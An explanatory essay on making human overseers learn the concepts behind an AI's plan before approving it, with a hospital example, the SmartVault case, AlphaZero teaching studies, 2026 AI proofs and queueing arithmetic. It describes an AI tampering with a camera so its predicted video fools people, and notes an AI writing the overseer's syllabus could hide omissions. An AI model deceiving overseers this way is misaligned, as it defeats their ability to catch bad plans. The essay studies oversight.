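# Teaching overseers before they approve AI plans, and whether it can keep pace with competition

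## What it means to teach overseers before they approve an AI's plan

Teaching before approval is a proposed way to keep people in charge of AI systems that make plans. The system proposes a plan, and a person with the authority to stop it decides whether it goes ahead. If the plan relies on an idea she doesn't know, she learns the idea before deciding. This is meant to address a weakness in ordinary sign-off, where a person can refuse only what she can see is wrong. But learning takes time, and an organisation that waits for it may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

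In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system plans antibiotic use, and the medical director must approve any change. The system proposes that the intensive care unit stop relying on one standard drug for a certain infection and alternate between two, switching whenever the laboratory sees resistance rise. The plan depends on collateral sensitivity, a phenomenon the director has never heard of, in which a bacterium that evolves resistance to one antibiotic sometimes becomes easier to kill with another. If that holds for these two drugs, each switch makes the resistant survivors easier to kill, but if it doesn't, the unit may breed bacteria that resist both.

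The overseer could approve the plan on trust because the system's last forty proposals turned out well. She could read a half-page summary, which might be entirely true: two familiar drugs, a rule for switching between them, no extra cost, and a forecast of a third fewer resistant infections. Or she could spend an afternoon learning what collateral sensitivity is, which mutations cause it and which cause resistance to both drugs, and then work through a few cases to show that she can use the idea. Only then would she have a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the strains in her own hospital, and whether the plan is sound depends on the answer.

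The director is an *overseer*, a person with the authority to approve or reject what an AI proposes to do. A *plan* is a set of actions towards a goal that an AI proposes before it acts. A *concept* is an idea that a person needs in order to predict what a plan will do and judge whether it is good, so not every unfamiliar idea counts. The director needs to know that some mutations never produce the weakness, but she doesn't need the name of the protein that pumps the drug out of the cell if knowing it wouldn't change her prediction or her judgment.

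*Teach-then-approve* is a rule that overseers must learn the concepts a plan depends on before they may approve it. The closest alternative is *approval on a summary*, where overseers approve a plan after reading a short account of it in terms they already know. The two differ more in vocabulary than in length. If the director read forty pages on the antibiotic plan that contained no ideas new to her, she would still be approving on a summary, and she would still have no reason to ask about the strains. Many plans contain no new concepts, and for those a summary is enough.

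### A summary and a request for approval

People have made very different guesses about how much of a burden any of this would be. Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) proposed that developers give the first AGIs one central aim, called "do what I mean and check". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can.) Such a system tries to work out what its user meant by an instruction and asks before doing anything important.

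Herd models this behavior on a good employee. When told to prepare a report for the first time, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When told to set up a European division, the employee brings the boss some possible plans instead of spending the budget, since each plan opens some opportunities and closes others. In the discussion under an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), Herd said the system would check with the user when its estimate of the consequences passes a threshold the user has set, or when it has conflicting readings of what the user meant. He has described briefly summarizing the plan and asking for the operator's approval as "pretty trivial overhead".

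For the step he describes, that seems about right. A model writes a summary in seconds, and a person takes minutes to read it. But much of the check's purpose is to catch misunderstood instructions, and the person who gave them already knows what she meant. If the hospital's system asked the director whether she wanted fewer resistant infections even if that meant more drug use overall, she could answer immediately. She couldn't answer a question about collateral sensitivity just from knowing what she wants. The European division falls between these cases. The boss wants a say because of the side effects, so consulting him is useful only if he understands them when he is told about them.

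Herd thought the idea suited a slow takeoff, in which months or years pass between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. He expected supervision to become more high-level as the systems improved. By the time of *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he was less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve. He still recommended the check, and added that having an AGI predict the outcomes of major requests before carrying them out would not be foolproof, but would help in proportion to how well the AGI predicts. However, even if the AGI's forecasts improve, nothing in this arrangement makes the overseer better at telling a sound forecast from one that leaves out something she would have objected to.

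### Why teaching might cost more than the AI itself

A much gloomier estimate concerns a much more ambitious kind of teaching. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that runs a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

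To predict that video correctly, though, the model must somewhere have represented the tampering. So the authors wanted to train an extra component, a "reporter", that answers plain questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If people could rely on the answer, they would not need to know how the tampering worked. (This matters for any teaching rule. A trustworthy "no" to a simple question can save an overseer a great deal of study.)

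People supply the reporter's training answers, so training could produce either of two reporters. One translates what the model has computed into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only where the video fools people, and nobody has correct answers to train on in those cases. One remedy is to make people harder to fool.

Christiano and colleagues simplify the problem by representing a person's understanding as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables ("the diamond is in the room", "this wire carries current") joined by probabilities. People extend their nets by "doing science", which here includes reading, going to school, arguing and running experiments. AI assistants could speed this up. Christiano and colleagues see many ways that training such assistants might go wrong, but they assume for the sake of argument that it works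 and that the assistants describe what they find as honestly as they can. A person taught this way then operates the vault, thinks of forms of tampering that an untaught person would miss, and labels the results correctly. A reporter that imitates untaught people now gets some training questions wrong, so training discourages that imitation.

The objection is that an assistant good enough to teach people everything the SmartVault AI has learned could plausibly take much more computation to train than the SmartVault AI did. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and it keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not anybody could understand it. Human understanding, even with assistants, grows through changes that people can make sense of. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect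 both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort, and either might take less for a given kind of knowledge. A developer who can't pay for the extra computation stops partway, and tampering can then go unnoticed if it relies on something people weren't taught. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that corrupts a computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting transistor physics that no human understands.

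Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They find it very plausible that training a model to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. They picture a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that make predictions, and in which people know little about those networks except that the predictions come true. They offer this as an intuition, without measurements to support it.

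Needing too much extra computation would rule out the strategy because the paper's goal is a *competitive* solution. Let B be the computation needed to train the "unaligned benchmark", a rival system built without any effort to make it report honestly, and let E be the extra computation that the honest version requires. A solution is competitive if E is small compared to B. Ideally, E also grows more slowly than B. If E grew as the square root of B, then a rival that took a hundred times as much computation to train would mean only ten times as much extra computation for the honest version. Teaching fails the test if E is several times B, because someone else could then build an equally capable system, without the explanations, using a fraction of the computation.

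### How much the objection proves

The method behind the argument sets a deliberately harsh standard. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails, and the builder must start again if that situation is coherent, however unlikely it is. The objection meets that standard because nobody can rule out knowledge that is easy to acquire by gradient descent and hard to teach. The exercise doesn't show how common such knowledge is. Christiano and colleagues concede that the counterexample is only superficially plausible, and that a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn would undermine it. They also suspect that if an AI came to think in terms of some deeper physics, science might be better than gradient descent at finding it. They worry most about a messier case, in which an AI models the world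 in a way that predicts well but corresponds to nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction.

Carrying the objection over to teach-then-approve takes some care, because the 2021 strategy aims at everything the AI has learned. An overseer needs only the concepts that one plan depends on. The medical director does not have to absorb all the microbiology in the hospital's system, and since collateral sensitivity is already in the human literature, her lesson requires no new science. Costs at that scale could be tiny even if total transfer is hopeless. (The nearest thing to a measurement for concepts that were new to everybody comes from chess, where researchers taught grandmasters ideas taken from the self-taught program AlphaZero.)

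But somebody has to choose which concepts the lesson covers. In the transistor example, people would have to know to study transistors. If the system that wrote the plan also writes the syllabus, an omission in the syllabus does the same damage as an omission in a summary, and the overseer will feel more confident for having passed a test. The 2021 argument assumes that the assistants are honest. Anyone who uses a teaching rule in practice has to justify that assumption, or else let the overseer and some independent experts ask about things the lesson left out.

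### Understanding a model that already exists

Letting gradient descent do the teaching could avoid the objection. Christiano and colleagues consider searching directly for the change to people's understanding that would most improve their predictions, so that people adopt the best available model instead of discovering it. In the worst case, that model lacks familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but could no longer say whether they liked what was happening. An overseer can face a smaller version of this problem. The definition of a concept includes both predicting what the plan will do and judging whether it is good, but a lesson can teach the first without the second.

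Their more hopeful reply is that understanding a finished model is a different task from discovering it. Science may be unable to find the AI's model within the budget, but once gradient descent has found it, people can inspect it and watch it make predictions. Suppose aliens were running our universe as a simulation and gave us the code, a computer, and the software that turns the output into video. Working out the rules from inside might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could look for the match between its parts and the things we know, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. They suggest that this could take "a mere few years".

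The reply replaces an amount of computation that looked prohibitive with years of human study. That is encouraging as an answer about computation, but it doesn't help an overseer who must decide by Thursday. The reply was not meant as a timetable, and it doesn't assume that anyone would have time to run the procedure. Its aim was to make a convincing case that a team could run it given enough time, because a description of how people would recognise the right match might then define a training target.

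Alignment Research Center's later post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, distinguishes more sharply between finding an explanation and making it understandable to people. It describes the hope that a computer could search for explanations of a model's behaviour while the model is being trained, using no more computation than the training itself. The simplest version supposes that an explanation is no bigger than the thing it explains, so GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would need an explanation of at most 175 billion parameters. This is not quite right, because simple rules can produce patterns that take far more space to explain than the rules take to state. A person could also never read an explanation that large. The post treats an explanation people can understand as a significantly higher bar than an explanation of any kind, and it reports neither a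 strong argument that the search is feasible in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says his group's research rests partly on a bet that explaining an interesting computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where mathematicians have managed to explain by hand the thousands of phenomena they found by hand, but he still puts the bet at less than 50-50. The explanations are also meant for machines to use in predicting and correcting a model's behavior, so even if the bet succeeds, it would still be unclear whether a hospital director could learn anything from them in an afternoon.

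### Computation, reviewers' hours and calendar delay

"Too expensive to compete" can therefore mean several things. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates how well a system performs, what it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. In one of its scenarios, an AI project reaches a threshold beyond which its system improves explosively. A rival whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, and the date a system is ready hardly matters. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) similarly divides what is lost by making a model behave as intended: worse performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before release. Leike thought that a 10% performance penalty might be prohibitive for a company selling a model to the public.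 For AI systems that do safety research, he could imagine tolerating a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty, but delay would still hurt because safety work has to keep up with everything else.

Both lists are about building AI systems, whereas a teaching rule applies each time an AI proposes a plan with new concepts. Teaching also takes overseers' time, which neither list counts separately. Leike's development cost, for instance, combines researchers' time, computing and the pay of people who rate the model's answers into one sum. For approvals, it is better to measure separately the computation used, the hours overseers spend, and the calendar time between the proposal and the decision.

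In the hospital, an assistant uses computation to prepare the lesson and mark the director's answers. Her afternoon of study takes up reviewers' hours, say four. The calendar delay depends on when she has a free afternoon and how long the laboratory takes to test the local strains after she asks. That might be nine days, most of them with nobody studying. If the hospital requires three overseers to learn the concept and they all do it on the same day, the reviewers' hours triple but the delay doesn't change. If the director learns in half-hour pieces between meetings, the delay stretches to weeks, even though she still spends only four hours.

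More computation can shorten the lesson, up to a point, by making it clearer, but it can't supply a second medical director at short notice. The 2021 objection is about the extra computation. An assistant that could explain everything with one per cent more computation would fully answer that objection, but it would still take up almost as much of the director's afternoon and the laboratory's week. Christiano now expects scarce human attention and coordination to limit the response if current safety methods fail, and adds that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Whether an organisation can use teach-then-approve depends mostly on how many hours its overseers have, how many plans compete for those hours, and how long the plans can wait.

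## How long it takes to teach the concepts behind one plan

For a single plan, teach-then-approve comes down to five steps.

1. List the concepts that the plan depends on and the overseer lacks.
2. Teach her each concept from worked cases.
3. Test her on new cases, without AI help.
4. Have her approve the plan, reject it, or send it back with questions.
5. Record what she learned and how she did on the test.

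A quick way to start the list of concepts is to ask the overseer what she expects the plan to do before anyone explains it to her. Suppose the medical director expects that alternating two antibiotics will breed resistance to both, while the system forecasts a third fewer resistant infections. Either the system is wrong or she is missing an idea. Agreement would prove less, since she might be right for a bad reason. An independent microbiologist should then check the list for omissions, so that it doesn't come only from the system that wrote the plan. Teaching the director about collateral sensitivity might take half an hour, because the idea has a name and a literature, and she already understands mutation and resistance. It would take much longer if the concept depended on four others that she also lacked. If nobody has a name for the idea, someone has to work out what it is before anyone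 can teach it.

To teach from cases, a teacher or an AI assistant shows the director some bacteria for which the switch worked and some for which it failed, and she predicts each result before seeing it. The failures matter most, because she learns from them when to distrust collateral sensitivity, which she couldn't learn from its definition. Two hours might be enough. A concept with unclear boundaries takes longer because it needs more cases. A concept also takes longer if its consequences are slow to trace, as with a change in hiring policy that causes harm three years later.

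A very short test is nearly useless, though an organisation in a hurry will want one. Suppose each question asks the overseer whether a small plan is sound or flawed. If the test has four questions and a pass mark of three, someone who guesses will pass 31% of the time. With twelve questions and a pass mark of ten, a guesser passes only 2% of the time, while someone who judges nine plans in ten correctly passes 89% of the time. The longer test takes an hour at five minutes a question, or six hours if the plans are complicated enough to need half an hour each. The overseer has to take it without AI help, because otherwise the score partly measures the assistant's ability.

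The overseer usually decides quickly. The delay comes from getting answers to the questions they now know to ask, such as whether anyone has tested the hospital's own strains. Recording the concept, cases, score and date takes a few minutes, and teaching for a later plan that uses the same concept can start from that record.

The director might therefore spend half an hour of the four on the list, two hours on cases, an hour on testing, and half an hour deciding and writing things down. The three hours of cases and testing are *teaching time*, which is the time an overseer spends learning a plan's unfamiliar concepts and taking the test. These figures are guesses about an imaginary hospital, but there is firmer evidence from chess.

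### Finding ideas in AlphaZero that people could learn

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives fuller counts.

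The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale for rating chess players, so it would score about 60% against the weaker one. The difference between them probably came from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and rates some lines of play above others. Inside its neural network, each position along a line corresponds to a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives every position in the preferred line a higher weighted total than the matching position in a rejected line:

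v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

They reversed the inequality for plans meant to prevent something. Many lists of weights would satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero and keep only those needed to make the distinction. They call this list a concept. It has no name or explanation, but if the same weights also separate preferred lines from rejected ones in other positions, those positions can serve as puzzles about the same idea.

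Some of the candidates were ideas people already had, and some applied to only one position. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers used a less trained snapshot of AlphaZero as a student. They picked the latest snapshot that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions, trained it on some of the puzzles, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both filters.

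After fifty passes through a small set of puzzles, the student network reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This fits the suggestion from Christiano and colleagues that understanding a finished model is a different task from discovering what it contains, though the student here was another copy of AlphaZero rather than a person.

The researchers could discard any concept that looked hard to teach, but an overseer needs to understand whichever concepts the plan depends on. If the antibiotic plan had depended on one of the concepts that failed the first filter, the director would have had to learn it or reject the plan.

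### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to learn from the moves alone.

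| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as six percentage points.) Across all four players, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

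One grandmaster partly learned the concept of provoking a small weakness before starting a long plan. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from a different square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The only apparent gain is that Black's king is a little more exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. This sacrifice leaves White better off, but it would lose if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before teaching and two of four afterwards.

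An overseer might approve that plan based on a summary that is true but leaves out the pawn, such as "White develops the bishop and later trades the queen for two pieces and a lasting advantage."

The 2023 version also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero prioritizes space (room for its pieces to move) over material (the total value of those pieces). Every strong player knows of this trade. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and people differ in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position, and that AlphaZero gives less weight to material. If that explains the failure, the grandmaster lacked a sense of when the trade is worth making. Testing whether an overseer can define a concept would not detect this kind of failure.

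### How far to trust the scores

Four people is a very small sample, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks somewhat too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, for a net gain of eleven. If each concept counts as one observation, those results can't give a standard error much below 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

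The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same final test. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that top players are less susceptible to it because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. They did run such a comparison on the student network, which improved significantly less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from the concept puzzles. However, a network trained on one concept also got better at random positions, so a grandmaster's gain could be partly general too. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, but with only four per concept, one phase could easily have got the harder ones.

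Four worked examples per concept were enough to change how world champions played, but it is less clear how many hours the learning took. The players had a fixed amount of time, which the main text of the journal version doesn't specify. The researchers think the players might have learned more with unlimited time, or with a chance to try out moves and see AlphaZero's replies.

The best learner still missed AlphaZero's choice in five of the twelve puzzles, which is a concern for an approval rule. An overseer's job is easier in one respect, because she only has to judge a plan she is given, and people can often recognise a good move that they would never have found. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice" after seeing them. But nobody tested whether they would have noticed a bad one. The scoring could not have shown this, because AlphaZero's move always counted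 as the correct answer, and a grandmaster who found a better one would have lost the point.

In chess, it hardly matters if a test only rewards agreement with the system, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and everybody agrees on what counts as winning. But an overseer's purpose is to catch plans that are mistaken or that aim at something she would object to, and she could pass such a test by learning to agree. So some of the plans in the test need to be flawed, in ways that only someone who understands the concept would notice.

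### How quickly people absorbed AI proofs in autumn 2026

The chess study reports test scores but not how many hours the teaching took, while the mathematics results of autumn 2026 have dates but no tests. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Willison (2026) noted on his blog that day. On 6 October, it released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson (2026) followed what happened in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, covered on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog (2026), appeared on 26 October, as did a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas,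 Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports on a committee of five experts that examined the Yang–Mills proof.

| Result | Released | What people had managed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | After 7 days, probably nobody had read and understood the 166 pages |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | After 1 day, a leading expert found the paper unreadable without AI help. After about 3 weeks, she gave talks on it |
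| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Within days, researchers had posted simpler proofs |
| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | After 8 days, five experts were still checking definitions. After 30 days, they had checked the first submission, and meetings to help people understand it were still to come |

The best record of someone learning the concepts comes from the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that, given a system of simple equations in which some assignment of values satisfies 99% of them, finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she texted him that the paper felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper mentioned earlier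 work without explaining why it applied, and scattered related claims over many pages. She asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced together an answer from all over the paper.

She was on sabbatical and spent essentially all her time on the proof for the next few weeks, working with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the last week of October she could give two whiteboard talks on it. Aaronson, her husband, thought she probably understood it as well as anyone did, though nobody tested her. If she worked forty hours a week for three weeks, she spent about 120 hours. OpenAI's model apparently needed about three hours per solved problem on average, so she may have needed around forty times as long to understand this proof as the model needed to produce it, even though she was one of the best-prepared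 people in the world.

But the next learners had it much easier. Moshkovitz came to think of the innovation as a single new construction, a code she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". She planned a two-hour talk for 4 November, with an hour on background and an hour on the construction. The first learner's 120 hours of work had become something she could sketch to specialists in one hour. An hour's sketch is not enough to check the proof, but an overseer often needs only that kind of outline and some cases to try it on.

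Some researchers understood the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis more quickly. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), slightly slower than exponential growth. Lance Fortnow wrote about it on 28 October, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release. Simplifying a proof usually requires understanding a good part of it, so at least a few people understood that much in under a week. Others took longer, and a 1 November post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog began with the explicit assumption that the recent OpenAI and Anthropic proofs were correct.

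People can also digest a result before it is published. On 5 October Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster algorithms for two classic problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had paid them to work through the solution and write it up so that people could follow it. This spared readers the struggle that Moshkovitz had, but Williams and Alman still had to spend the time. This arrangement is more useful for teach-then-approve because the explanation is ready when the overseer needs it.

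### Deciding whether a proof proves the right thing

The Yang–Mills committee's work was closer to an approval. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so the experts didn't have to verify the logic by hand. They had to decide whether the theorem the computer had checked was the one OpenAI had announced. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was really Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission had passed by 25 November.

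Checking the steps could not have revealed that gap, because every step was valid. Finding it took people who already knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to be. An overseer reviewing a plan must similarly judge whether success as the plan defines it is the success she wants. Here, five specialists needed up to a month to make that kind of judgment about one result. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short, fixed hold before release is worthwhile, but thought the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it. With no wider agreement in place, they released the rest of OpenAI's material that day, marked as unassessed.

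The committee's job was broader than teaching. OpenAI assigned a team of outside experts to each of its three late-October announcements, the Chinese outlet DoNews reported in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). Each team was to read and verify the proof, write an explanation, check the credit given to earlier work, and decide how to release the material. The thirty days therefore include much work that an overseer wouldn't have to do, but exclude the meetings where the wider community would learn the ideas.

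### Why plans would usually be harder than proofs

Most overseers would start with much less background knowledge than these learners had. Moshkovitz had spent about seventeen years on her problem. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses an OpenAI proof that begins where his 2016 paper stopped, and even he expected to need some time to digest it. The chess players were world champions. Organisations choose overseers for their authority and general judgment, so a medical director may know less microbiology than a second-year doctoral student in the field.

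The mathematicians could also study a proof that a computer had already checked. Yuen presumed that the proof he studied was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version. A learner who trusts a proof can assume that she has misunderstood any step that seems absurd and keep reading, but an overseer who does the same with a plan may miss the flaw that she is there to catch.

A Lean check guarantees less than it seems to when an AI has written the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains that such code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that as of mid-November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers. Only about 45% of those papers came with Lean code, and a sign error invalidated three of the others. Still, Lean allows far more checking than is possible for a plan about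 the world. A computer could check that the hospital's forecast follows from its assumptions, but not that the bacteria in the intensive care unit behave as assumed. Checking that requires growing them in a laboratory, and someone has to know that this is needed.

Teaching an overseer may take less time than Moshkovitz's experience suggests. The problems were among the hardest open problems in mathematics, and the 6 October papers were badly written, with little apparent thought for human readers. An AI trained to teach might have saved her weeks. She was also trying to follow an entire proof, which is more than an overseer needs. Most business or hospital plans probably contain nothing as strange as the new code in the Unique Games proof.

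Based on both kinds of evidence, an afternoon per concept seems a reasonable first guess when the concept is already in textbooks and the overseer knows the surrounding field. When the concept is new to everyone, the first person to learn it may need several weeks, and the people she teaches may need a few hours each. An overseer from outside the field has to learn its basics first, which could easily take longer than learning the new concept itself.

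## Working out whether approvals can keep up with the flow of plans

An afternoon spent teaching a concept is a small delay if it happens once. An organisation that teaches before every approval needs to know how much the wait slows each project, how long plans queue for the same few overseers, and how soon there will be more plans than those overseers can review. Simple arithmetic gives rough answers. The inputs below are invented, so anyone designing a rule should substitute their own.

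### How much teaching slows one project

Suppose a project used to take 100 working days, including 5 for approval. An AI system now does the other 95 days' work 50 times as fast, in 1.9 days. If approval still takes 5 days, the project takes 6.9 days, which is about 14.5 times as fast as before. If teaching triples the approval time to 15 days, the project takes 16.9 days, which is about 5.9 times as fast as before.

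This is an application of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. If approval took a share *a* of the original time, and AI speeds up the rest *s* times, then

speed-up = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/s)

To include teaching, replace the first *a* with the new approval time as a share of the original project, here 15%.

| AI speeds up the other work | Speed-up, approval on a summary | Speed-up, teach-then-approve |
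|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 50 times | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| Without limit | 20 | 6.7 |

The relative delay from teaching grows as AI gets faster. A rival that approves on a summary finishes 1.7 times as fast as an organisation that teaches when AI speeds up tenfold, and 2.4 times as fast when it speeds up fiftyfold. The ratio can never exceed three, because teaching only tripled the approval time. The ratio has no upper limit if the rival skips approval altogether.

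A tenfold speed-up may be closer to present experience than a fiftyfold one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour working days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, though a company will naturally pick a favourable case.

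The formula only applies if work on the project stops during approval. If the AI can work on another project while it waits, the organisation finishes this one later but loses little of its total output. Overseers could also start learning while the AI is still working, but this would save at most the 1.9 days that the work takes. A better AI tutor that halved the ten extra days would save five, so the project would take 11.9 days and the speed-up would recover to 8.4. A second panel of overseers would not speed up a project that already has its panel's full attention.

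The approval time here is calendar time, so an organisation can also cut it without shortening the lesson, for example by booking the laboratory before the lesson starts.

### How waits build up when plans share a panel

So far we have assumed that overseers can start on each plan as soon as it arrives, but they usually have other plans to review first. *Reviewer load*, written ρ, is the hours of review that plans demand divided by the hours that overseers have. The backlog grows for as long as the load stays above 100%, but waits become surprisingly long even before it reaches that level.

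Take a panel of three overseers who each give ten hours a week to reviewing, and who each spend four hours on every plan, as the medical director did. The panel has 30 hours a week and a plan uses 12 of them, so each plan occupies the panel for an average of S = 0.4 weeks. The panel can handle at most 2.5 plans a week. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a plan's arrival to the decision is

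time to decision = S / (1 − ρ)

| Plans per week | Reviewer load | Average time to decision | Average number of undecided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 days | 0.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 weeks | 4 |
| 2.4 | 96% | 10 weeks | 24 |
| 2.5 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When the flow rises by a fifth, from two plans a week to 2.4, the wait becomes five times as long. This is because the time the panel has in an average week to clear the backlog from bad weeks falls from six hours to 72 minutes.

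The model assumes that plans arrive at random, that one panel reviews them in order, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. More consistent review times would shorten the queue. If every plan took exactly twelve hours to review, the average times would be 1.2 weeks at two plans a week and 5.2 weeks at 2.4. The queue would be longer if plans arrived in bursts, as they would if a team of AI agents all finished on the same night.

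The averages also apply to a panel that has been receiving plans at a steady rate for a long time. A panel that starts with nothing waiting and receives 2.4 plans a week would take years to reach the ten-week average. So a comfortable first few months is weak evidence that the panel is big enough.

When a panel is close to its capacity, a small saving in time per plan can make the wait for a decision much shorter. If an AI tutor cut the panel's work from twelve hours per plan to nine, then at 2.4 plans a week the load would fall to 72% of capacity, and the average time to decision would fall from ten weeks to just over one. At one plan a week, the same tutor would save less than two days. Splitting the 2.4 plans between two panels would bring the average down to about five and a half days, but only if each plan went to one panel. If both panels had to learn every concept, each would be as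 busy as before.

Laboratory time doesn't count towards the load, since the panel can learn the concepts for the next plan while it waits.

Organisations that run many agents at once will probably meet this problem first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

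### How soon growth fills a panel

A panel at 40% load looks generously staffed. If the number of plans doubles every four months, it is full in a little over five. The time until a panel is full is

months until full = d × log₂(1/ρ)

where *d* is the doubling time in months and ρ is the load today. With d = 4 and ρ = 0.4, that gives 5.3 months. The load reaches 80% after four months, so the panel goes from half-idle to overwhelmed in well under half a year.

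Four months after the panel reaches capacity, five plans arrive each week, but it can still decide only 2.5. About 19 plans are waiting by then, and a new one waits nearly eight weeks for a decision. After another four months, about 100 are waiting, and the wait is roughly nine months.

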